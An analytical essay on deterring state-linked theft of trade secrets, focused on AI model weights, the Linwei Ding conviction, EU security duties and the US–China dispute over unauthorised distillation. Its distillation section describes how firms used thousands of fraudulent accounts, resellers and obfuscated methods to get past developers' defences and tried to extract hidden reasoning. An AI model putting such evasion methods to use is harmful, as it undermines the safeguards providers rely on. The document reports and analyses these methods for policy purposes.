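The EU first used its own sanctions for cyber attacks in July 2020, when its targets included two Chinese men and a company in Tianjin that it linked to APT10's campaign against service providers. Under the EU's rules, penalising a person does not amount to accusing a state, so member states can act without agreeing on who gave the orders.

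The US Commerce Department's Entity List can do more damage to a manufacturer than a fine. Anyone sending American goods, software or technology to a listed company needs a licence, which the department often refuses. In October 2018 the department listed Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese maker of memory chips. Days later prosecutors accused the company of stealing designs from the American chipmaker Micron. American suppliers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's plans for mass production collapsed.

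The Commerce Department said it put Jinhua on the Entity List because the company's chips threatened American suppliers of military systems, so it did not have to prove theft. In February 2024 a federal judge acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved their case, but the company stayed on the list. The department can therefore act quickly and without a court, which also means it can ruin a company that a court later clears.

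Tariffs are even less targeted, since they fall on importers and on Chinese exporters that stole nothing. A little-known alternative is for the US International Trade Commission to ban imports of goods made with stolen secrets. In a 2011 case about Chinese railway wheels made with an American company's secret process, an appeals court confirmed that the commission can do this even if the theft happened abroad. Such a ban takes away the thief's profits in the US without punishing a whole country, but it doesn't stop sales elsewhere.

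Countermeasures have the strictest legal conditions. The injured state must normally first call on the responsible state to stop. It may then suspend an obligation it owes that state, such as a duty under an air transport agreement to let its airlines land. The response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must end when the breach does. If the injured state has blamed the wrong government, it has itself broken the law. Governments have mostly avoided these risks by choosing responses, such as sanctions, that they consider lawful without being justified as countermeasures.

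### When theft pays

A simple test puts these penalties together. For a thief who cares only about average gains and losses, theft pays if

**gain > chance of attribution × chance of a response × loss imposed**

Suppose, for illustration, that a stolen design is worth $100 million to the thief and that a response by the victim's government would cost the thief $400 million. If the chance of attribution is 50% and the chance of a response after attribution is 20%, the thief's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × $400 million, or $40 million, so the theft is profitable. Perfect attribution would raise the expected loss only to $80 million. Keeping attribution at 50% but raising the chance of a response to 60% would raise the expected loss to $120 million, making the theft unprofitable. A government that already identifies half of the thieves may therefore gain more from responding more often than from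 improving attribution.

Even when a court convicts a company of theft, the company can pay far less than the damage it caused. Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, stole control software from its American supplier AMSC in 2011. An American court put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. In 2018 it fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the legal maximum, and Sinovel settled with AMSC for $57.5 million.

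Trade makes a response to theft less likely, because a penalty also costs the country that imposes it. If sanctions on the thief would prevent $100 million of future theft but provoke retaliation costing American exporters $150 million, the American government would probably do nothing, and a thief who made the same calculation would expect that. In November 2025, as part of its trade truce with China, the United States suspended a new rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It also reportedly shelved plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telephone companies. Both decisions suggest that trade talks can make a response to Chinese hacking less likely, though neither was about trade secrets.

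Repeated dealings can deter theft because the thief's country has future business to lose. In the first example, suppose a response would also end future licences and sales worth $700 million to the thief's side. The possible loss rises to $1.1 billion and the expected loss to $110 million, just enough to make the theft unprofitable on average. But the victim's country would lose future business too. If that makes it half as likely to respond, the expected loss falls to $55 million and the theft is profitable again. A government can sometimes make its later threats believable by accepting one costly dispute.

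The test leaves out some things that matter to states. An air force may want an engine design so badly that no fine would outweigh its value. The people who benefit from a theft are also often not the ones punished for it, as when a manufacturer gets the design and an intelligence officer goes to prison.

The test must also count only losses that the thief could avoid by not stealing. If China expects to bear $300 million of the $400 million penalty anyway, through tariffs or export controls imposed for other reasons, theft adds only $100 million to its losses. Even certain attribution and a certain response would then only cancel the gain. The American threat of sanctions in 2015 was better designed in this respect, because China could still avoid the penalty by changing its behaviour, or at least by promising to.

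## Stolen model weights and research secrets under existing rules

Existing agreements treat the theft of AI model weights differently from the theft of research secrets, mostly by accident, because the negotiators were thinking of drawings and formulas. Weights are the numbers learned in training, and a company that steals them has a finished product it can run at once. Research secrets, such as unpublished training methods and chip designs, are closer to the drawings for a jet engine. A company that steals those drawings still has to learn to build the engine.

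### Why weights are an unusual target

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that a leading closed model, whose developer keeps the weights secret, costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The weights are the result of that spending on computing power, training data and experiments with methods. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) points out that someone who steals them could therefore, in some cases, use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

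The file is small for something so expensive:

**file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter**

The parameters are the numbers in the model. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. Storing each number in one byte halves the file size and usually reduces quality only slightly.

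The thief also needs chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the two-terabyte model would take at least 25 of them, and running it would take some extra memory. Many companies could rent that number. Serving millions of customers would take thousands, so export controls on chips would still limit what a thief could do with a stolen model.

A developer can't recall a model's weights once they have been leaked or stolen. In March 2023, shortly after Meta began giving researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already downloaded them. A state that stole weights would probably keep them to itself, and the developer might never learn how many copies existed. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

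*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, calls having a model's weights functionally equivalent to having trained it. This is true for using the model but not for building the next one, because the thief gets neither the training data nor the developer's experience. Models also become outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, which anyone can download, so by that estimate stealing a closed model gains the thief less than a year.

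Research secrets can stay valuable for longer than model weights, because a better training method may improve every later model. They are also easier to take. An engineer can remember which setting keeps a long training run from failing, or that a promising approach leads nowhere, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. A few pages can describe how to connect thousands of chips. A company is very unlikely to notice a transfer that small, though it might notice an unexplained transfer of two terabytes.

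Courts also struggle with secrets that employees carry in memory. Employees may generally take their skill and experience to a new job but not their former employer's specific secrets, and in AI research the difference is often unclear. Weights are simpler in this respect because no one could arrive at the same trillion numbers independently.

### The evidence on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. AI companies have had other breaches, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology. Newspapers reported a year later that OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI.

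The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The owner of a copied file still has the original, and a spy agency has strong reason to keep its use of the copy secret. A theft would be harder to hide if a company sold a service built on the stolen model, because the developer might recognise its model from the service's answers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known attempt to assess how well developers could resist a determined state. It defines five security levels, and a developer reaches a level when it can probably stop attackers of the matching strength.

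| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Attackers' budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Individual professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

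Nevo and colleagues judged existing security insufficient and thought that even large investments might not stop the most capable states. By early 2026, some developers had publicly committed to protecting their weights from criminal groups and insiders, which is roughly level 3, while others had made no such commitment, according to Bengio and colleagues. They thought a coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly, but that securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years.

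### The conviction of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer for training large models, but they included no model weights.

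While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then founded one himself. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before resigning.

Prosecutors eventually charged him with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and that they weren't trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. They described the files as personal notes to help him remember his work, The Wire China reported. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts.

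In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven espionage convictions. Unlike trade secret theft, economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power. They had also argued that he meant to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. The judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding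 acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

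On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given it seed money in exchange for shares. It also sanctioned three Chinese entities linked to MiraclePlus. The department used the wording of the 2022 act on trade secret theft, which it had first applied to a Russian broker in February. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified countermeasures, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said China's AI achievements came from long investment in research and had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

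Prosecutors had unusually good evidence in this case because Ding lived in California and Google cooperated. They proved the theft but could not prove the link to the Chinese state. A government that accused a foreign agency of hacking a developer would also have to prove a link to the foreign state, probably with less cooperative witnesses.

### One theft under five instruments

Suppose an intelligence agency in the United States or China breaks into a frontier developer's computers in the other country and copies a model's weights. The agency keeps one copy for its own hackers and gives another to a company at home, which sells a service built on it. Which country is the thief makes little difference to most of the legal analysis.

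Secret weights should qualify as a trade secret under the WTO's TRIPS Agreement, since they are valuable and the developer guards them. Copyright protection is less certain because a training program, rather than a human author, produces the numbers. As with other secrets, a company that knowingly received the weights is an easier legal target than the agency that stole them. The case would start in the courts of the company's own country and could go to the WTO if those courts refused to hear it.

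The developer would still have to prove that the company was running the stolen model. Similar answers would not prove this, because the company could say that it had trained its own model on outputs from the developer's model, which raises different legal questions. A court order might end the company's service, but it would not affect the agency's copy.

The 2015 pledge covers hacking to steal confidential business information only if the purpose is to help companies. If a government stole a model's weights and gave one copy to a company and another to an agency's hackers, the pledge would cover only the company's copy. The government could also say that it took the model for security reasons and thought of the company later. That excuse would be more plausible than with most stolen technology, because the same weights can write advertisements and find flaws in an enemy's software.

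Export controls don't stop hackers from stealing a model, because hackers don't apply for licences. The controls are more useful after a theft. If a Chinese company has the stolen model, the United States could put the company on the Entity List, making it harder for it to buy the chips it needs to run the model for many customers.

Secrecy agreements among allies don't bind a rival. They might apply, but only if the agency had taken the weights from an ally's computers and a government had classified the weights, for example because the developer had used secret data to adapt the model for an army. The ally would then have to report and investigate the loss. For an ordinary commercial model in an ally's data centre, the San Francisco Declaration encourages cooperation but provides no remedy.

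Both cybercrime conventions treat the break-in as a crime, but a government is unlikely to prosecute its own officers for it. The Budapest Convention could still help American police if the hackers used a rented server in Germany, because German police could preserve the evidence and hand it over.

| Instrument | Does it cover the theft? | Who could complain? | What could follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
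| TRIPS | Doubtful for the agency; yes for a company that knowingly uses the weights | The developer in court; its government at the WTO | Court orders and damages; possibly permission to retaliate, unless the losing state blocks the ruling by appealing |
| 2015 pledge | Only if the purpose was to help companies | The victim's government | A public accusation, and sanctions under national law |
| Export controls | Not the break-in | Nobody, since the controls are national | The victim's government can restrict sales of chips and software to the company |
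| Allied secrecy agreements | No, unless an ally held classified weights | The government that supplied them | An investigation by the ally; less sharing in future |
| Cybercrime conventions | Yes, as a crime by individuals | The victim's police and prosecutors | Requests for evidence or extradition, which the thief's government can refuse |

If an employee with access to the weights carried them out on a drive, the pledge and the conventions' offence of illegal access would probably not apply, and TRIPS would fit better. The same is true of most research secrets. Taking drawings of a listed chip abroad could also break export control law.

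The victim's government could also prosecute the company that received the weights, but this can take many years. In July 2026 the US Justice Department dropped its 15-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group that it had accused of stealing DuPont's process for making white pigment. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice*, the case set lasting precedents for prosecuting foreign state-owned companies, but criminal court is often the hardest place to get a result.

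### The duty to secure models in the EU

None of these instruments obliges a developer to protect an ordinary commercial model, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers the most capable ones. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyber threats. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the since-withdrawn American rule on weights.

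*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. American and Chinese developers that sell there so have the same duty as European ones. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

"Adequate" leaves much open, so a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. A company that signs it has to:

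- state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state;
- protect the weights until it either publishes or securely deletes them;
- report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, to the authorities within five days of learning of it.

The code exempts any model that is weaker than one anybody can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

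The reporting duty may be the most useful part, because it would give regulators their first reliable information about thefts that companies now keep quiet. But the minimum level of protection is modest, roughly RAND's third level, and the agency in the example would probably get past it. The act may also not cover models that a developer uses only internally, even though a company's strongest model is often one it hasn't released. Gardhouse and colleagues, writing about AI agents, add that the act leaves companies a lot of discretion and needs expert regulators whom governments struggle to pay for.

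### Whether every agreement depends on the developer's security

Even a well-written agreement depends on what the developer did before the theft. A developer that took no reasonable steps to guard its weights has no trade secret to defend, and if it kept poor records of who opened which files, its government will struggle to identify the thief. Good security also shortens the list of suspects, because only a few states could steal from a developer with level 4 security. Penalties can at best discourage the next theft, because nobody can make a thief forget what it learned or be sure that it has deleted a model.

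On this view, governments should spend less effort on new promises and more on securing developers. But no developer can reliably keep out the most capable states, so governments still need a way to discourage those states from trying. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank what would improve AI security most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems came first. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies do not sell deterrence strategies.

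Developers also have less reason to pay for security than society might want. A theft costs them sales, but other people bear much of the harm if someone misuses a stolen model that lacks safeguards. A developer that slows down to secure its systems may also lose ground to a rival. Gekker and colleagues therefore want governments to pay for protections that no company would buy on commercial grounds, and to share classified warnings about foreign hackers. *Certified Safe* goes further, proposing that developers be required to get government approval before they start training a model. Regulators could then find weak security before the weights exist, though a developer waiting for approval could fall behind competitors in countries without such a rule.

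## The dispute over training AI models on a rival's outputs

Even if a developer keeps its AI model's weights secure, rivals can learn from the answers it sells. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and developers routinely do it with their own models. In 2026 American companies, and then the US government, accused Chinese companies of doing it on a huge scale without permission. Unauthorised distillation breaks the owner's terms of use, but governments and lawyers disagree about whether it is theft.

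### How one model learns from another

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before choosing each token, it gives every possible token a probability. According to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In this form, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher". For a language model, training adjusts the student to make this loss as small as possible:

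**loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)**

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives three words probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.89. It is lowest, about 0.80, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training to reduce the loss therefore teaches the student the teacher's most likely word and also how likely each alternative is.

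Customers of a paid service usually see only the text. If the teacher outputs the first of the three words, the student's loss for that token is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and the student learns nothing directly about the other two. Over many answers to the same question, the average loss is the same 0.89. Text can therefore teach the student as much as the probabilities would, but it takes many more answers.

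For this reason, distillation through a paid service mostly means producing training data. The rival sends questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model on them. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes other uses. The teacher model can write out its reasoning step by step, clean a dataset, or grade the student model's attempts at problems. Grading is especially valuable for tasks that are hard to check automatically, such as rewriting a large program in another programming language.

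None of this gives the rival the model's weights. Toner, who leads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, told the Senate that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale. It can, however, let a developer shorten or skip some stages of training its own model.

### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

The largest precise figure comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which reported more than 16 million exchanges between three Chinese companies and its Claude models. Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. Coding tasks can be long, so an average of 10,000 tokens is a plausible assumption, and it gives:

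**16 million × 10,000 = 160 billion tokens**

CNAS reports that Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, estimated that the exchanges totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. If the exchanges were short chats of 1,000 tokens each, the total would be only 16 billion.

Pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from much of the public internet, takes far more text. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, reported pretraining its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 160 billion tokens are about 1% of that, so they could not have replaced pretraining.

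The later phases need much less. The research group Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 model learned from about 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples in one of these phases, and 160 billion is 25 times as many. But the three companies' shares were very unequal:

| Company | Exchanges reported | Tokens at 10,000 each | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning and grading |
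| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | Using tools and computers, coding, data analysis, images |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | Coding and using tools |

CNAS argues that even a third of the total would exceed R1's set of examples "by orders of magnitude". By Lambert's estimate, a third would be about 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek's actual share was under 1% of the total, so it was smaller than the R1 set. Exchanges that Anthropic missed, or that involved other companies' models, would add to these figures.

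### The accusations from February to April

American suspicions of DeepSeek go back at least to January 2025, when it released R1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reported that OpenAI also said in the letter that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

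Anthropic, which doesn't sell Claude in China, said on 23 February that the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them through resellers. These resellers spread requests over many accounts and mix them with ordinary customers' traffic. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to CNAS, the developers, cloud companies and routing services that handle the requests each see only part of a campaign, and their privacy promises to customers limit what they can tell one another.

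Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses, payment methods and other data attached to the requests. Some of this data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release. This evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic described the records without publishing them. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and used the findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

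Congress and the White House acted in April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) a week after its introduction on 15 April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess such campaigns and publicly list those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them.

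On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent government departments a memorandum accusing entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", the Asia Times reported. The memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with AI companies and exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, according to The Next Web. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* that the memorandum needed specific penalties and a link to chip policy.

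### From the July threats to the November documents

In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, a new model that was cheaper than American ones and winning American customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert campaigns that amount to theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Kratsios also defended "legitimate" distillation as vital to open models.

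OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The accusation that Moonshot trained on Fable's answers also implies that it collected and used them very quickly, because Anthropic released Fable on 9 June and switched it off for more than two weeks that month.

On 8 September three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the broadest accusation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. It accused all six of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

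The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering the answers could make them less useful to distillers, but customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing it.

Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, after both DeepSeek models had first appeared. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates they give still don't fit. They also say that Moonshot distilled GPT-oss-20b, although OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to download.

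In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. Its report, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes distillation spreading from academic experiments into industry. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

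These documents are stronger evidence than an unsourced accusation because the researchers described their own methods. They also show how ordinary the practice is, since the researchers published it under their own names. Their few thousand answers are a tiny number compared with Anthropic's figure of 16 million exchanges. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

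### China's answer

China rejects the accusations and the premise that distillation is improper. The day after the September advisory, its commerce ministry called distillation a common practice and "a neutral technical means" that companies everywhere use, including American ones, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry accused the United States of politicizing a normal technical and commercial matter to keep its monopoly on computing power and data and to suppress competition. It offered to discuss AI with Washington as an equal but promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry also spoke of unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*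 (2026).

China's commerce ministry had also said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Chinese state media added that the advisory gave no evidence and that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

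China's version of the double-standards charge is only partly convincing. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation. An American company can therefore distil R1 without breaking its terms or using false accounts.

China has a better example in Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies generally distil one another's. The US government does not appear to have threatened xAI. The government could answer that xAI is not a foreign rival and that nobody has accused it of running thousands of false accounts, but whether a company is foreign has nothing to do with whether it has stolen anything.

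Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of model outputs could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases, according to an American official quoted by Reuters, but made no concrete commitment. Any action would therefore depend on which conduct counts as theft.

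### Whether answers sold to customers can be secret

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, thinks a trade secret claim would very probably fail in American courts, mainly because answers that any customer can buy are not normally secret. A copyright claim would be no stronger, because distillation doesn't copy the model's code and American law doesn't protect text that a machine wrote without enough human authorship. The developers have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

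The best argument that distillation can violate trade secret law is that millions of answers reveal something that a single answer does not. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, an American appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed against people who had collected life insurance quotes in bulk, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Sokhansanj replies that the quotes came from a private database and that the case also involved allegations of copied code. Toner suggests that if distillation let a company recreate a competitor's training data, a court might treat this as acquiring a trade secret by improper means.

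The claim is stronger if a rival obtained a model's hidden reasoning. Many American developers don't show customers the full reasoning their models produce before answering, partly to keep rivals from training on it. Sokhansanj accepts that obtaining it would change the case but saw no evidence that anyone had. But Anthropic reported that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and the September advisory lists extracting reasoning among the companies' tactics. A model can also write a plausible explanation on request, which may differ from its hidden reasoning. The public evidence does not show which the companies obtained.

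### Breach of terms under TRIPS

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using model outputs to build competing models. The WTO's TRIPS Agreement lists breach of contract as an example of conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", so a company that breaks these terms under a false name would probably fit that description. A company that bought access from a reseller may never have accepted the terms itself, but the list also includes inducing someone else to break a contract.

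Dishonesty alone is not enough, however, because obtaining a published answer dishonestly does not make it a secret. The United States might do better to rely on the Paris Convention's rule against unfair competition, which TRIPS incorporates and does not require a secret. Even then, it would have to show that Chinese courts had denied American companies a remedy, and no such case appears to exist.

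### Copying or illegitimate access

Sokhansanj proposes to stop calling distillation theft and to act instead against the way companies gain access to models. American computer fraud law supports distinguishing how a company gains access from what it does with the outputs. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not exceed their authorised access merely by misusing information they are allowed to see, so breaking a website's terms is usually not a crime. Returning under a false identity after the developer has closed the account is more serious. An appeals court has upheld convictions of people who used others' credentials to get protected records from a public website.

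On the other side, Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls the campaigns industrial-scale theft. American developers spend billions on their models and need to earn the money back. If rivals extract the same abilities cheaply and give them away, the developers end up subsidising their competitors. Distilled models may also lose the original's safeguards and end up in Chinese military systems.

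Sokhansanj answers that AI developers have themselves learned from open software, published research and the writing of millions of people. If these developers owned what others could learn from their models' answers, a few companies would gain even more control over the industry.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. The Just Security article recommends starting with national security powers rather than the 2022 act on trade secret theft, because it is unclear whether outputs qualify as trade secrets. Kratsios objected only to covert distillation. Both sides therefore object to fake accounts and evasion, and differ mainly on whether the government should also punish the copying itself.

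The access approach fits existing law better, and investigators can look for false accounts more easily than they can trace an ability from one model to another. But a company that openly bought access through a permitted account and then trained a competing model on the answers would break a contract without committing fraud. Its model would be just as capable, and just as likely to lack safeguards, as one trained through false accounts. If the danger is what the copied model can do, policing access addresses only part of it.

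### Government awareness and the 2015 pledge

In 2015, China and the United States pledged not to "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The September advisory alleges only that the Chinese government is likely aware of the activity, and the pledge does not clearly cover a government that merely tolerates what others do.

Some evidence suggests that the Chinese government does more than know about the distillation of American models. The Chinese government documents that Reuters examined encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper and easier for manufacturers to use, but they do not tell companies to distil American models. CNAS cites a congressional finding that large resellers in China route traffic through state-linked telecom companies. This is weak evidence of state support, since these companies carry much of the country's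 internet traffic.

On the public evidence, distillation does not clearly break the pledge. Since the July meeting in Chengdu, Chinese officials can no longer easily claim ignorance. If they later gave one of the named companies money specifically to distill American models through false accounts, the United States could argue that this was knowing support. It would still have to show that the conduct was theft of trade secrets or other confidential business information, which is difficult because the models' answers are sold openly.

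### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Estimates of distillation's effect differ widely, partly because each side's policy depends on them. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thought it was unlikely to be even the main factor, and warned against making policy on the assumption that Chinese progress comes only from theft.

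A direct test of how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that a full test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues instead that the companies are fiercely competitive and technically skilled, so they would hardly put so much effort into distillation if it were useless. That is good evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much. The advisory argues that the sheer scale of distillation proves it is the core of the companies' strategy, but scale doesn't show how much distillation helps either.

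DeepSeek fits poorly with the strongest version of the American claim, because it was one of China's leading developers despite having by far the fewest reported exchanges with Claude. But the advisory accuses it of also using many other models, so Anthropic's count may miss most of its distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also fits the claim poorly. In July, British and American government testers found it significantly worse than other leading models at hacking, one of Fable's particular strengths. But the public version of Fable had strong safeguards against such use, so Moonshot may have had little to copy.

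The most direct evidence came in late November. Z.AI missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, its next large model, that month, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot reportedly began distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

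If these reports are right, losing access to distillation delays a model. But they rely on anonymous sources, and the same Z.AI source expected the new American limits on computing power to cause further delay. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week and said a new design let it match models about three times its size or more. Distillation probably saves Chinese developers time and money on particular skills, but they could probably build strong models without it.

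### What the United States has done and held back from

By early December 2026 the United States had publicised the campaigns, raised them with China and begun helping companies detect them. A later presidential memorandum told defence and intelligence officials to work with willing companies on protecting models from theft or replication, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. H.R. 8283 does not appear to have become law. No sanctions or Entity List entries based on distillation appear to have followed Bessent's threat in July.

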